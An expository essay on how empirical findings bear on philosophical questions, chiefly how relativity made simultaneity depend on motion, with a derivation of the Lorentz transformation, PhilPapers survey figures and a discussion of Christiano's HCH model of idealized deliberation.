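# Empirical discoveries that changed philosophical questions about time, mind and morality

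## How an observation can bear on a philosophical question

Several scientific discoveries have changed debates that philosophers once conducted with little help from experiment. Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, conflicts with the everyday idea that the whole universe shares a single present moment. Charles Darwin proposed natural selection as a cause of moral feelings, and some philosophers have since argued that moral beliefs with such a history lack justification. In the twentieth century, neuroscientists recorded electrical activity in the brain that precedes simple voluntary movements, and the recordings became evidence in the dispute over free will. In each case scientists observed something and philosophers then argued about what followed, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the observation and how much a careful thinker could have managed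 without it.

Philosophers call a claim *a priori* if a person can know it, or have good reason to believe it, without relying on observation. They call a claim *empirical* if it depends on observation or experiment. The claim that 2 is the only even prime number is a priori, because a short proof establishes it and checking more numbers would add nothing to the proof. The claim that Mars has two moons is empirical, because it took a telescope to discover them. A person may still need some experience to understand an a priori claim. Most people learn the word "prime" from a teacher, for example, but the proof doesn't rely on the teacher's testimony.

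### From a finding to a conclusion

Suppose a zoologist establishes that lobsters feel pain. Many people would conclude that it is wrong to boil them alive. That conclusion does not follow from the finding alone. It also requires a moral claim, roughly that it is wrong to cause pain when one could easily avoid doing so. A philosophical assumption that connects an empirical finding to a philosophical conclusion in this way is called a *linking premise*. A cook who thinks that only the pain of rational creatures matters could reject this premise, and so accept the zoologist's finding without concluding that it is wrong to boil lobsters alive.

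The arguments that philosophers have built on relativity, evolution and brain recordings share this form, and critics often attack the premise that links the observation to the conclusion. David Chalmers (2014) gives a general reason for this in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, which tries to explain why philosophers agree so much less on their big questions than physicists or mathematicians do on theirs. He argues that observations and theorems almost never yield a strong philosophical conclusion without further "bridging premises", which opponents can usually deny without giving up much. Often those premises are about as controversial as the conclusion. Scientists rely on background assumptions too, and a determined theorist can protect almost any theory from awkward data by adjusting them. But scientists do drop theories whose defenders have to strain too hard, and they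 largely agree on which inferences from data to theory are acceptable, whereas philosophers have far fewer inferences that they accept so widely.

An inference from an observation to a philosophical conclusion can depend on an extra assumption even when it looks purely logical. Chalmers observes that philosophers have converged less than scientists on answers to their big questions, and he concludes that they have converged less on the *truth*. His conclusion needs the further, plausible assumption that scientific agreement is at least as likely as philosophical agreement to be agreement on the truth. If scientists had all settled on falsehoods while philosophers moved slightly closer to correct answers, the observation would hold but the conclusion would be false.

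### What an observation can contribute

The lobster finding supplies a premise. Observations can play at least three other roles, all of which appear in the arguments about time, morality and agency.

An observation can fix a quantity that theory leaves open. Newton's theory of gravitation entails that if a small moon circles a planet at distance *a* and takes time *T* to complete an orbit, the planet's mass is

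M = 4π²a³ / (GT²),

where *G* is the gravitational constant. The theory is compatible with a planet of any mass whatever. Somebody has to measure the distance and period of a Martian moon before the formula gives the mass of Mars, and *G* itself comes from laboratory measurements. A theorist who already has Newton's laws can get as far as the formula at a desk, and no further.

An observation can also suggest a possibility that nobody had considered. The platypus has fur, feeds its young on milk and lays eggs. Such an animal was always logically possible, and a naturalist could have described one without seeing it, but few would have thought to.

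Finally, an observation can show that a source of belief is unreliable. Suppose someone believes it is noon because a clock says so, then learns that the clock stopped yesterday. Her discovery removes her reason for believing it is noon, but it isn't evidence that the time is different. Philosophers who use evolution to argue against morality are trying to make this kind of argument, as are psychologists who doubt people's reports of their own reasons. Such an argument needs its own linking premise, that a belief loses its support when its causes have no suitable connection to its truth. The clock example leaves open how close the connection has to be, which is a philosophical question.

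Something that merely suggests an idea needs no linking premise, because it doesn't support the idea. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. The daydream may explain what led him to the idea, but chemists accept it on the evidence of how benzene reacts and what later measurements revealed. Such support can come long after the idea. Greek philosophers proposed that matter consists of atoms more than two thousand years before physicists' experiments convinced the doubters.

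The claim that philosophers "needed" physics to rethink time could mean that, without the physics, nobody would have had the new idea or that nobody would have had good reason to believe it. It is hard to test what people would have imagined, because history happened only once. Claims about reasons are easier to examine, since one can check which premises of the argument rest on observation.

### What it means to change a question

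Here, a discovery changes a philosophical question when it changes which answers a well-informed person can defend. It need not produce agreement. Chalmers thinks philosophical argument usually produces "sophisticated disagreement", in which defenders of a view learn which extra commitments they must take on, and refined versions of the view replace crude ones. *Presentism*, the view that only what is present exists, is an example. Presentists in 1850 didn't need to discuss light signals or moving observers, but today they must if they want colleagues to take their view seriously.

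Chalmers and David Bourget polled philosophers in 2009 and 2020, and the results give some idea of how much disagreement remains. They sent the 2020 PhilPapers Survey to 7,685 philosophers, including regular faculty in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, and philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. 1,785 (23%) completed it. Everyone received 40 main questions and a random 10 of 60 additional ones, and could choose to answer the rest. Respondents could accept a view or only lean toward it, endorse more than one, or write in their own. The percentages below combine acceptance and leaning, and exclude people who skipped the question or said they knew too little about it.

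| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Time | B-theory 38.2%, A-theory 27.2%, other 36.2% |
| Temporal ontology (which times are real) | Eternalism 39.9%, presentism 18.4%, growing block 17.0%, other 24.9% |
| Free will | Compatibilism 59.2%, libertarianism 18.8%, no free will 11.2%, other 11.4% |
| Meta-ethics | Moral realism 62.1%, moral anti-realism 26.1%, other 11.8% |

*A-theorists* hold that one moment is objectively present and that time really passes, while *B-theorists* hold that events are only earlier than, later than or simultaneous with one another. *Eternalism* is the view that past, present and future events are equally real, and the *growing-block view* is that only the past and present are real. *Compatibilism* is the view that people can act freely even if earlier events fully cause what they do. *Libertarians* about free will think that an action isn't free if earlier events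 fully cause it, and that people do sometimes act freely. *Moral realism* here means the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes.

No theory of time had a majority 115 years after Einstein's paper, and almost one in five of those who answered favored presentism, the view that relativity is supposed to have weakened most. The figures on time are based on fewer answers than the others. About 1,120 people answered the question on A-theory and B-theory, compared with more than 1,750 on free will, which suggests that many philosophers have no settled view on time. Temporal ontology was also among the additional questions, so people willing to answer extra questions are overrepresented. Bourget and Chalmers corrected for that, and for gender and specialization. The percentages for eternalism and presentism both fell, but eternalism still had more than twice the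 support of presentism.

None of this shows how much science changed philosophers' views. To measure that, we would want similar polls from 1909 and 1809, as Chalmers says of the 2009 survey, and there are none. Among philosophers who answered both the 2009 and 2020 surveys, support for most positions changed by less than two percentage points. Some philosophers would also reject the terms of the present question. In 2020, about 73% accepted or leaned toward the existence of a priori knowledge, and 18.5% denied it or leaned toward denying it. That minority would say that thought cannot produce knowledge without help from observation.

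Chalmers allows that science sometimes comes close to deciding a philosophical question. His short list of partial exceptions includes the bearing of relativity on presentism, although modified forms of presentism still have serious defenders. He thinks neuroscience and psychology have left the problem of free will wide open, and that empirical results produce consensus even more rarely in ethics. The 2020 figures do not contradict him, since a majority can form for reasons that have little to do with experiments. But they do not quite fit any simple ranking of the cases, because compatibilism has a clear majority and eternalism does not.

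### Closed deliberation and HCH

One way to find out what new observations contribute is to imagine reasoning without them. *Closed deliberation* is reasoning, however long, that receives no new observations or experimental results after it begins. It can still use earlier knowledge, as when a scholar retires to a cabin, never reads another journal, and reasons from what they remember.

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018; first posted in 2016) describes an idealized process that takes the cabin example to its limit. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person called Hugh receives a question and has access to a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had access to the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult a further copy, and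 so on without limit. Each copy has the question from the copy above, access to the machine, and whatever Hugh already knows.

Readers commenting on the post wondered how such a process ever produces an answer. If every Hugh simply passes his question to another copy, no copy ever answers it. One commenter, Vaniver, suggested that Hugh answer a question himself when he can, and otherwise split it into easier ones. Faced with a theorem he can't prove, he may see that three smaller results would be enough, and ask about each separately. The copy who receives one of them either proves it or splits it again. Eventually the pieces are easy enough to prove directly, and the copies pass their answers back up. Christiano conceded that if the questions never become easy enough to answer directly, his definition doesn't pick out a single process. Many patterns of answers would then satisfy it, including,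 perhaps, one in which every copy returns the same brainwashing message, and somebody would have to rule out the bad ones.

Another reader proposed a finite version of the process with ten levels, in which each person thinks for one day and may put ten questions to the level below. The total is about 1.1 billion days of thought, or three million years. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to go from no calculus to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravitation, at least if copies could also pass one another references to other copies. He added that most people were less optimistic. The reader was not persuaded, since a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. The guess concerns reasoning power and doesn't cover what Hugh would have to know about light, falling bodies or the orbits of planets before the first day began.

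Christiano wanted a precise stand-in for a person's "enlightened judgment", the view they would reach after thinking a matter through properly. Some proposals for giving AI systems their values appeal to this kind of idealized reflection. HCH is exactly defined, and he thought it the best specification available, though with plenty of problems. In another version of *Humans consulting HCH* he calls it "a pretty problematic model" with few competitors. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes the idea as what a person would think about a topic given arbitrarily long to think. *Epistemology of HCH*, an essay on how to interpret the proposal, mentions an intuition that any model of enlightened judgment ought to respect, which is that the judgment shouldn't change without additional information. This intuition is reasonable,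 but it leaves open how much the judgment might change once information does arrive.

As Christiano defines HCH, its only inputs are the question and what Hugh already knows. Extra copies of Hugh add hours of thought but no observations, because they all have the same memories. The same is true of a stronger variant that Zhu describes, in which the copies can also message one another directly and write to a shared memory.

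Other variants of deliberation allow new evidence. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, a related essay, Christiano imagines spending a few days on a question with all the ordinary tools, including experiments, and an oracle that reports his own considered answers to other questions. He points out that even this would not yield the exact weight of Mars unless he already had enough information to work it out or could collect it in that time. One could stipulate that the person knows the result of every possible experiment, but a machine built to act on the person's judgment would not have those results and would still have to run the relevant experiment.

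Christiano doubts that the gap is a real drawback, because a person of good judgment who lacks a fact can suggest running an experiment. One might add that the person could work out beforehand what would follow from each possible result, a strategy known as *front-loading*. The reply works well for the weight of Mars, since anyone who lacks the number knows that there is one to find. It is less help to someone who has not noticed that there is anything to measure.

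## How simultaneity came to depend on motion

Before 1905, hardly anyone doubted that two distant events either happen at the same time or do not, and that the answer is the same for everybody. Isaac Newton had built this assumption into his mechanics. In the *Principia* (1687), he distinguished absolute time, which passes uniformly and which nobody can observe, from the measures of time that people get from clocks. His laws gave him good reason to do so. They imply that a body free of forces covers equal distances in equal times, so there must be a fact about which times are equal even if every real clock runs unevenly. Matias Slavov explains in *Time as an Empirical Concept in Special Relativity* that Newton's framework also determines which events are simultaneous: those with no absolute time between them. An observer's motion therefore makes no difference to whether two events are simultaneous.

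Immanuel Kant disagreed with Newton about what time is, but his account was no more open to experiment. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he argued that people can't draw the concept of time from experience, because they can't perceive events as simultaneous or successive unless they already represent them in time. John Locke had thought that we get the idea of time by noticing that our perceptions follow one another, but on Kant's view, noticing this already requires a grasp of succession. Kant concluded that time is an a priori form that human minds bring to experience, and it is hard to see how an experiment with light could correct such a form.

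Newton's mechanics gave no way to tell absolute rest from steady motion in a straight line. Passengers on a cruising airplane, for example, pour coffee just as they would on the ground. An *inertial frame* is a system for assigning places and times to events from the standpoint of something moving steadily in a straight line. The *principle of relativity* is the claim that the same laws of physics hold in every inertial frame. Mechanics satisfied this principle, but by the late nineteenth century the theory of light did not seem to.

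### A state of rest that nobody could find

Nineteenth-century physicists came to think of light as a wave and assumed that it needed a medium to travel through, which they called the *ether*. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell worked out that light is a wave in the electric and magnetic fields. His equations gave it a single speed in empty space, *c*, about 300,000 kilometers per second, however the source moves. A speed has to be relative to something, and physicists took this one to be relative to the ether. The earth travels around the sun at about 30 kilometers per second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so they expected an "ether wind" to blow past it and make light go faster in some directions than in others.

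Physicists first looked for effects proportional to *v*/*c*, the earth's speed divided by the speed of light, and found none. Augustin Fresnel explained this by proposing that when a transparent substance with refractive index *n* moves at speed *v*, it adds only *v*(1 − 1/*n*²) to the speed of the light inside it. If the fraction is exactly 1 − 1/*n*², no experiment of that sensitivity can reveal the ether wind. In 1851 Hippolyte Fizeau tested the formula by sending light through flowing water, with the current and against it. The flow changed the speed of the light by only part of the water's speed, in good agreement with Fresnel's formula.

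In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for a much smaller effect, proportional to the square of *v*/*c*, or one part in a hundred million. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along perpendicular paths and recombined them into a pattern of bright and dark fringes. An ether wind would have shifted the fringes as the apparatus turned. Michelson and Morley saw no shift of the expected size. John Norton (2003), in *Einstein's Special Theory of Relativity and the Problems in the Electrodynamics*, points out that this experiment, which textbooks often present as the one that led to relativity, is weak evidence on its own. Newton had believed in an *emission theory*, in which light leaves its source at a fixed speed relative to the source, as bullets leave a gun. Anyone who still believed this would have expected Michelson and Morley's result. The result troubled physicists because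 they had strong evidence that light was a wave in an ether.

Stellar aberration, a much older observation, raised a subtler difficulty. In the 1720s James Bradley found that the apparent positions of stars shift over the year as the earth's direction of travel changes. Someone running through vertical rain with a tall, open hat has to tilt it forward for the drops to reach the bottom. Likewise, an astronomer has to tilt a telescope by up to *v*/*c* radians, about 20 seconds of arc. The ether theory explains this easily if the star is at rest and the earth moves. But if we use Newton's rules for changing frames to redescribe the scene with the earth at rest and the star moving, the wavefronts come straight down from the star and the telescope needs no tilt. It seems, then, that astronomers could use aberration to discover whether the earth is really moving.

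The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz showed in 1895 that they couldn't. He had found a way to turn a solution of Maxwell's equations for a system at rest in the ether into a solution for a moving one. To do this, he had to replace the time *t* with what he called "local time", which at low speeds is *t* − *vx*/*c*², where *x* is the position along the direction of motion. This tilts the wavefronts by the angle needed for the astronomer to see the same aberration in both cases. Lorentz also worked out that moving bodies must shrink slightly along their direction of motion, which accounted for Michelson and Morley's result. He went on believing in the ether and regarded local time as a mathematical device.

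*On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies* (Einstein, 1905) begins with a magnet and a loop of wire. If the magnet moves toward the wire, its changing magnetic field creates an electric field, which drives a current. If the wire moves toward the magnet, no electric field arises, but the charges in the wire feel a force because they are moving through a magnetic field. The current is the same in both cases, so Maxwell's theory, as physicists then understood it, gave two different explanations of an effect that depends only on relative motion. Einstein later recalled that he found the idea of two fundamentally different cases "unbearable". He decided that the presence of an electric field must depend on the observer's motion, much as a car's kinetic energy is large for someone at the roadside and zero for the driver.

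### Synchronizing distant clocks

Einstein postulated that the principle of relativity extends to electricity and light, and that light travels through empty space at speed *c* regardless of how its source moves. These postulates seem to conflict. Someone who chases a light beam at half the speed of light ought to find it moving away at only half its usual speed, but if the same laws hold for her, she must measure *c* as well.

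In his notes to Einstein's paper in Physics LibreTexts' *Appendix A (Part 1)*, Benjamin Crowell observes that the postulate about light is redundant if Maxwell's equations are among the laws that hold in every inertial frame, because the equations already fix the speed of light. He suspects that Einstein listed the postulate separately for readers who were used to thinking of the equations as a partial description of an ether.

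To measure the speed of light over a distance one needs a clock at each end, and the clocks have to agree. Einstein asked what this agreement amounts to. Someone standing on a platform can see that a train arrives just as the hand of her watch reaches 7. She can't make the same direct comparison with a train in another city. Einstein's answer was to send light from a clock at A when it reads *t*<sub>A</sub>, reflect it at B when the clock there reads *t*<sub>B</sub>, and receive it back at A when the clock reads *t*′<sub>A</sub>. By definition, the clocks agree if

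*t*<sub>B</sub> − *t*<sub>A</sub> = *t*′<sub>A</sub> − *t*<sub>B</sub>.

If the light leaves at noon and returns two microseconds later, the clock at B should have read one microsecond past noon when the light reached it. Norton uses an equivalent test in which each clock flashes when it reads zero and a person midway between them checks that the flashes arrive together.

The definition stipulates that light takes as long to travel from A to B as from B to A. Nobody can check this without clocks that are already synchronized. The standard English translation of Einstein's paper makes him sound more dogmatic than he was, with its claim that a common time for A and B "cannot be defined at all" without the stipulation. Norton notes that in the original German, Einstein wrote only that one can now determine a common time by making the stipulation.

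Much of the theory is still factual. If a moving lamp passes a lamp at rest, and both flash at that moment in the direction it is moving, Einstein's postulate implies that the two flashes will travel side by side. Under an emission theory, the moving lamp's flash would pull ahead. Experimenters can check whether the flashes stay together without comparing distant clocks.

Suppose two lamps stand at the ends of a long platform, and a woman in the middle sees their flashes arrive together. Both flashes traveled the same distance to reach her, so she judges that the lamps flashed simultaneously. A man traveling steadily from the left lamp toward the right one sees the platform move to the left. In his frame, the woman is moving away from the right-hand lamp's light and toward the left-hand lamp's light, so the light from the right has farther to go. Both flashes also travel at speed *c* in his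 frame, and he agrees that they reach her together, so he concludes that the right-hand lamp flashed first. By the principle of relativity, neither of them has a better claim to be at rest, so whether the flashes were simultaneous depends on the frame of reference. This is called the *relativity of simultaneity*.

Einstein's calculation gives the size of the disagreement. Take two clocks moving at speed *v*, with the clock at B a distance *L* ahead of the clock at A as measured in the frame we are calling stationary. Light from A has to catch up with B, which takes a time *L*/(*c* − *v*). On the way back it meets A coming toward it, which takes *L*/(*c* + *v*). People who travel with the clocks nevertheless set the clock at B to read halfway through the round trip. In stationary time, halfway is

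½[*L*/(*c* − *v*) + *L*/(*c* + *v*)] = *Lc*/(*c*² − *v*²).

The light actually reaches B later than this, by *Lv*/(*c*² − *v*²), so by stationary standards they have set that clock too far back. An event at position *x* and time *t* lies *x* − *vt* ahead of A, if A starts at *x* = 0. Substituting this for *L* gives the time in the moving frame, up to a scale factor. Einstein fixed the factor by symmetry, since changing to the moving frame and back must restore the original values, and the scale cannot depend on whether the motion is to the left or the right. The result, with *t*′ for the time in the moving frame, is

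*t*′ = γ(*t* − *vx*/*c*²), where γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

The term *vx*/*c*² also appears in Lorentz's local time. Because it contains *x*, two events with the same *t* but different *x* have different *t*′.

Put the lamps 300 meters apart, the left at *x* = 0 and the right at *x* = 300 meters, and have both flash at *t* = 0. Let the man travel at 0.6*c*, which makes γ equal to 1.25. Light covers 300 meters in one microsecond, so *vx*/*c*² for the right-hand lamp is 0.6 microseconds. In his frame the left lamp flashes at *t*′ = 0 and the right lamp at

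*t*′ = 1.25 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.75 microseconds.

The right-hand lamp flashes three quarters of a microsecond earlier.

One can check this by calculating how long each flash takes to reach the woman in the middle. Lengths also depend on simultaneity, because measuring a moving platform requires marking where both ends are at the same time. In the man's frame the platform is shorter by the factor γ, so the lamps are 240 meters apart and each is 120 meters from the woman, who is moving at 0.6*c*. Light from the right gains on her at 0.4*c* and takes 1 microsecond to reach her. Light from the left and the woman approach each other at 1.6*c* and meet after 0.25 microseconds. For the flashes to arrive together, the right-hand lamp must have flashed 0.75 microseconds before the left-hand one.

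Both observers have already allowed for the time light takes to reach them, so that delay does not explain their disagreement. Someone moving at 0.6*c* in the other direction would find that the left lamp flashed first. Observers can disagree about the order of two events only if the events are too far apart for light to get from one to the other in time, so neither flash could have caused the other. At everyday speeds the effect is tiny. For a passenger on an airliner flying over the platform at 250 meters per second, the flashes would be less than a trillionth of a second apart, which helps explain why nobody had noticed the effect.

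The two postulates are now compatible. The woman who chases a light beam measures its speed as *c*, using clocks she has synchronized in her own frame. The formula also implies that a moving clock runs slow, an effect called time dilation. A clock moving at 0.6*c* relative to a frame advances 0.8 seconds for every second that passes in that frame.

### Tests with atomic clocks

If there were a true state of rest, very good clocks might reveal it. *International atomic clock comparison achieving 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ uncertainty* (2026) describes a recent attempt by physicists at national laboratories in Britain and Germany. Each laboratory built a clock around a single ytterbium ion, and a 2,220-kilometer optical fiber connected the two. Over 12.6 days of usable data from March and April 2025, the clocks' rates agreed to within about five parts in 10¹⁸, or one second in more than six billion years.

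The laboratories are at different places on a rotating earth, so they move at slightly different velocities, and the difference changes direction throughout the day. If the speed of light varied with direction relative to some preferred frame, the ratio of the clocks' rates would rise and fall once per rotation. The physicists took the rest frame of the cosmic microwave background as their candidate. They measured a parameter α, which is exactly zero in special relativity, to be −2.4 × 10⁻⁹ with an uncertainty of 2.3 × 10⁻⁹. That is consistent with zero, and the uncertainty is almost five times smaller than in the best previous test of this kind. They had to correct for the tides, which change the gravity at each site and would otherwise have caused a daily variation in the data that looked a little like a violation of relativity.

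Such tests have become several orders of magnitude more precise in ten years, according to Christian Sanner's contribution to *Fundamental physics with quantum sensors in space* (2026). Sanner proposes comparing ytterbium clocks on earth with one in orbit, whose direction of motion changes much faster. Still, no test of this kind could detect an ether that leaves no observable trace, which is what Lorentz's ether was becoming.

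### How Einstein reached the result

Norton (2016) argues in *How Einstein Did Not Discover* that Einstein began with problems in electrodynamics, even though his paper begins its argument with clocks. By Einstein's own count, the theory took him "seven and more years", and he spent nearly all of them on these problems. By the end of 1901 he was convinced there was no state of rest to find, and he wanted to rewrite Maxwell's theory without one.

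Few documents survive from this period, so Norton has reconstructed the attempts largely from later remarks. Einstein had come to suspect from the magnet and the wire that electric and magnetic fields change into one another when the observer's motion changes. With Newtonian time, a rule like this works for two of Maxwell's four equations, but the other two need a different rule. Einstein then tried to turn Maxwell's theory into an emission theory. Among other difficulties, a light wave would have to carry a record of how fast its source was moving, but light waves seemed to have no properties besides intensity, color and polarization.

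In a 1922 lecture in Kyoto, Einstein recalled that he had spent almost a year trying fruitlessly to modify Lorentz's ideas. Then he took the problem to his friend Michele Besso. After a long discussion he suddenly saw the answer, and the next day he told Besso that he had solved it. He finished the paper about five weeks later, so Norton places the analysis of simultaneity in the last five or six weeks of the work.

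Norton doubts that even this final step began with clocks, and in *Discovering the Relativity of Simultaneity* he suggests that Einstein may have seen it in stellar aberration and Fizeau's experiment with moving water. Einstein told the physicist Robert Shankland in the early 1950s that these had influenced him more than the Michelson–Morley experiment. He had certainly read Lorentz's treatment of aberration, because he said in a 1955 letter that in 1905 he knew Lorentz's work of 1895 but not what came later. The editors of his collected papers quote the letter in their notes to *Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*. For Lorentz, a moving earth and a moving star were physically different cases. To someone who already believed that only relative motion matters, they were the same case described in two frames. The tilt of the wavefronts would then have to come from the change of frame, and so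 would the local time that produces it, which would make local time simply the time in the new frame.

Norton calls this a conjecture, and no surviving statement confirms it. Einstein's remarks to Shankland came almost half a century later and didn't explain how the observations had helped. But none of his recollections describe him discovering the result by thinking about clocks either. His long struggle with electrodynamics is much better attested, since he described it repeatedly and to different people.

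Norton has another argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's memory. If an emission theory were true and Newton's rules for combining speeds held, the man traveling past the platform would find that light from the right-hand lamp moved faster than light from the left, by exactly enough to make up for the extra distance. He would agree with the woman that the lamps flashed together, and Einstein's definition of simultaneity, unchanged, would give Newton's absolute time. Later derivations of relativity do without light, but Einstein's analysis of clocks yields a surprising answer only because of what he had learned about light. Norton doubts that all the generations before Einstein had just failed to think hard enough about the word "simultaneous".

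The experiments and equations were not enough by themselves either. Lorentz had the mathematics, and Henri Poincaré had interpreted local time as the time clocks would show if they were synchronized with light signals. But Poincaré considered the choice of synchronization rule a matter of convenience and does not seem to have thought he had discovered anything about time. Norton thinks this was reasonable. Physicists already accepted that heat flows only one way even though the underlying particles' motions are reversible. They could likewise have kept believing in the ether while accepting that no experiment reveals it.

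Einstein wrote in his autobiographical notes that reading David Hume and Ernst Mach had "decisively furthered" the reasoning that led him to question absolute simultaneity. In a 1915 letter, he gave more credit to Hume than to Mach and added that positivism, which confines knowledge to what experience can support, had suggested relativity "without requiring it".

Einstein took a theory of concepts from Hume and Mach, according to Norton (2004) in *How Hume and Mach Helped Einstein Find Special Relativity*. Both held that a concept represents something real only so far as it has a basis in experience. They also wrote about time, and Mach attacked Newton's absolute time as an idle metaphysical notion, but neither discussed whether observers in relative motion agree on which distant events are simultaneous. Einstein reportedly illustrated their view of concepts with the word "hunchback", which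 would mean nothing to him if there were no conceivable way to find out whether a man had a hunched back. He applied the same standard to simultaneity at a distance and found that experience did not settle what it was. Mach would have discarded such a concept, but Einstein kept it and gave it a new definition. Norton suspects that Hume mattered more to Einstein because Hume's philosophy seemed to allow this.

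Some philosophers think this makes relativity depend on a discredited theory of meaning. William Lane Craig reads Einstein as a *verificationist*, someone who holds that a statement is meaningless if nobody could in principle test it. Slavov disagrees. Einstein wanted the concepts of physics to connect clearly with experience, but he also called them free creations of the human mind, and he distinguished between an event and anyone's observation of it. The calculation about the lamps needs only the two postulates and the rule for synchronizing clocks. A view about concepts matters when someone proposes that there is also an absolute simultaneity that no experiment can detect.

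Einstein thought the philosophy alone could not have produced the theory. In his 1916 obituary of Mach, he wrote that Mach might well have discovered relativity if physicists had been puzzling over the constancy of the speed of light when Mach was young. Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* was in print by 1740, long before physics gave anyone a reason to doubt that distant events share a single time.

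## How much of relativity could have been worked out without experiments

In 1905 Einstein derived his formulas from two postulates, one of them about light. Five years later Vladimir Ignatowsky, a physicist in Berlin, asked what could be derived without the postulate about light. In *Some general remarks on the principle of relativity* (1910), he kept the principle of relativity and assumed that space is uniform and has no special direction. These assumptions determine how to convert one observer's times and distances into another's, except for the value of one number.

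### The derivation

Ignatowsky only sketched his algebra. *The path to Special Relativity* (Koekoek, van Holten and Wyder, 2021) and *Derivation of the Lorentz transformation without the use of Einstein's second postulate* (Galiautdinov, 2023) give fuller versions, and the main steps need only school algebra.

Take two inertial frames. The second moves at speed *v* along the *x*-axis of the first, and their origins coincide when the clocks at both origins read zero. An event has position *x* and time *t* in the first frame, and *x*′ and *t*′ in the second.

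If space and time are uniform, the conversion can't treat a meter in Berlin differently from a meter on Mars, or a second today differently from a second tomorrow. It therefore has to be linear:

*x*′ = *Ax* + *Bt*,  *t*′ = *Cx* + *Dt*,

where the four coefficients depend only on *v*. Newton would have set *C* to 0 and *D* to 1 without discussion. Galiautdinov calls it a significant departure from Newtonian mechanics just to keep *C* in the equation, because two events with the same *t* can then have different values of *t*′.

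The origin of the second frame always has *x*′ = 0, and in the first frame it moves along *x* = *vt*. So *B* must equal −*Av*, which gives *x*′ = *A*(*x* − *vt*).

The next step uses the equivalence of the frames. If the second frame moves at *v* relative to the first, the first should move at −*v* relative to the second. This needs an argument, even though it looks obvious, because the two observers use different clocks and rulers. Galiautdinov's argument uses a pair of identical spring guns. As the observers at the two origins pass each other, each fires a ball in the direction in which the other is receding. If the first observer's ball keeps pace with the second observer, then the second observer's ball must keep pace with the first. Otherwise the two frames, or the two directions, would not be equivalent. The first origin stays at *x* = 0, so in the second frame it has *x*′ = −*Avt*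 and *t*′ = *Dt*, and its velocity is −*Av*/*D*. This must equal −*v*, so *D* must equal *A*.

Call this shared coefficient γ, and write *C* as −γ*nv*, where *n* might still depend on *v*. Then

*x*′ = γ(*x* − *vt*),  *t*′ = γ(*t* − *nvx*).

The conversion back to the first frame must follow the same rule with −*v* in place of *v*. Since neither direction is special, γ and *n* keep their values when *v* changes sign, so *x* = γ(*x*′ + *vt*′). Substituting for *x*′ and *t*′ gives

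*x* = γ²(1 − *nv*²)*x*, and therefore γ = 1/√(1 − *nv*²).

The last step brings in a third frame, which moves at speed *w* relative to the second. Let *n*<sub>v</sub> and *n*<sub>w</sub> be the values of *n* for the two speeds. Applying the rule twice gives

*x*″ = γ<sub>v</sub>γ<sub>w</sub>[(1 + *n*<sub>v</sub>*vw*)*x* − (*v* + *w*)*t*],

*t*″ = γ<sub>v</sub>γ<sub>w</sub>[(1 + *n*<sub>w</sub>*vw*)*t* − (*n*<sub>v</sub>*v* + *n*<sub>w</sub>*w*)*x*].

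A direct conversion from the first frame to the third must also follow the rule, which gives *x* in the first line and *t* in the second the same coefficient. So *n*<sub>v</sub> = *n*<sub>w</sub>. The two speeds were arbitrary, so *n* is the same for every pair of frames. The first line also gives the speed of the third frame relative to the first:

*u* = (*v* + *w*)/(1 + *nvw*).

### Three kinds of world

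The constant *n* has the units of one over a speed squared. If it is zero, γ equals 1 at every speed, *t*′ equals *t*, and speeds simply add. This is Newtonian physics, in which all observers agree about which events are simultaneous.

If *n* is positive, 1/√*n* is a speed, *k*. Two events a distance *x* apart with the same *t* differ in *t*′ by γ*nvx*, so simultaneity depends on motion, as it does in Einstein's theory. Anything that moves at *k* in one frame moves at *k* in all of them, because putting *w* = *k* into the formula for combining speeds gives *u* = *k* whatever *v* is. Combining two speeds below *k* always gives a speed below *k*. For example, 0.6*k* and 0.6*k* give about 0.88*k*. No frame can move at *k* or faster, since γ would be infinite or imaginary.

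The argument so far does not involve light, and experiments have to establish that light travels at *k*. Koekoek and colleagues point out that photons could have had mass, in which case light would travel more slowly than *k* and special relativity would still be true.

If *n* is negative and *k* stands for 1/√(−*n*), the formulas are those for rotating a sheet of graph paper with *x* along one axis and *kt* along the other. Time behaves like a fourth direction in ordinary Euclidean space, and changing speed amounts to a rotation. A rotation can be large enough to reverse the order of events. Suppose the second frame moves to the right at 2*k* relative to the first, and the third moves to the right at 2*k* relative to the second. The formula gives *u* = 4*k*/(1 − 4), so the third frame moves to the *left* at 4*k*/3 relative to the first. The coefficient of *t* in the conversion from the first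 frame to the third is −0.6, so if someone at rest in the first frame lights a fuse and stays beside it until the firework goes off, the explosion happens before the fuse is lit in the third frame.

Physicists reject a negative *n* for various reasons. Pelissetto and Testa (2015), in *Getting the Lorentz transformations without requiring an invariant speed*, call it unphysical because repeated rotations eventually bring one back almost to the starting point. Koekoek and colleagues instead cite the observation that muons, unstable particles that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere, last longer when they move fast. With a negative *n*, they would decay sooner. Without this observation, one could still rule out a negative *n* by assuming that causes precede their effects in every frame. Few people would want to give that up, but it is an additional assumption.

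Ignatowsky first called *n* positive, reasoning that it is one over the square of a velocity, but then admitted that his argument did not determine the sign. To find the sign and the value, he wrote, "we must now turn to experiment". Measuring a moving meter stick would give both, but the contraction is too small to detect directly, so he turned to the electric field of a moving charge. By Maxwell's theory, surfaces of equal potential around the charge are spheres flattened by a factor √(1 − *v*²/*c*²). The principle of relativity requires a factor √(1 − *nv*²), so *n* = 1/*c*².

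### Reading the constant off running water

Ignatowsky noted that any phenomenon could be used to find the value of *n*, since *n* is the same for all of them. Fizeau's experiment with light in flowing water, done almost sixty years earlier in 1851, would have worked.

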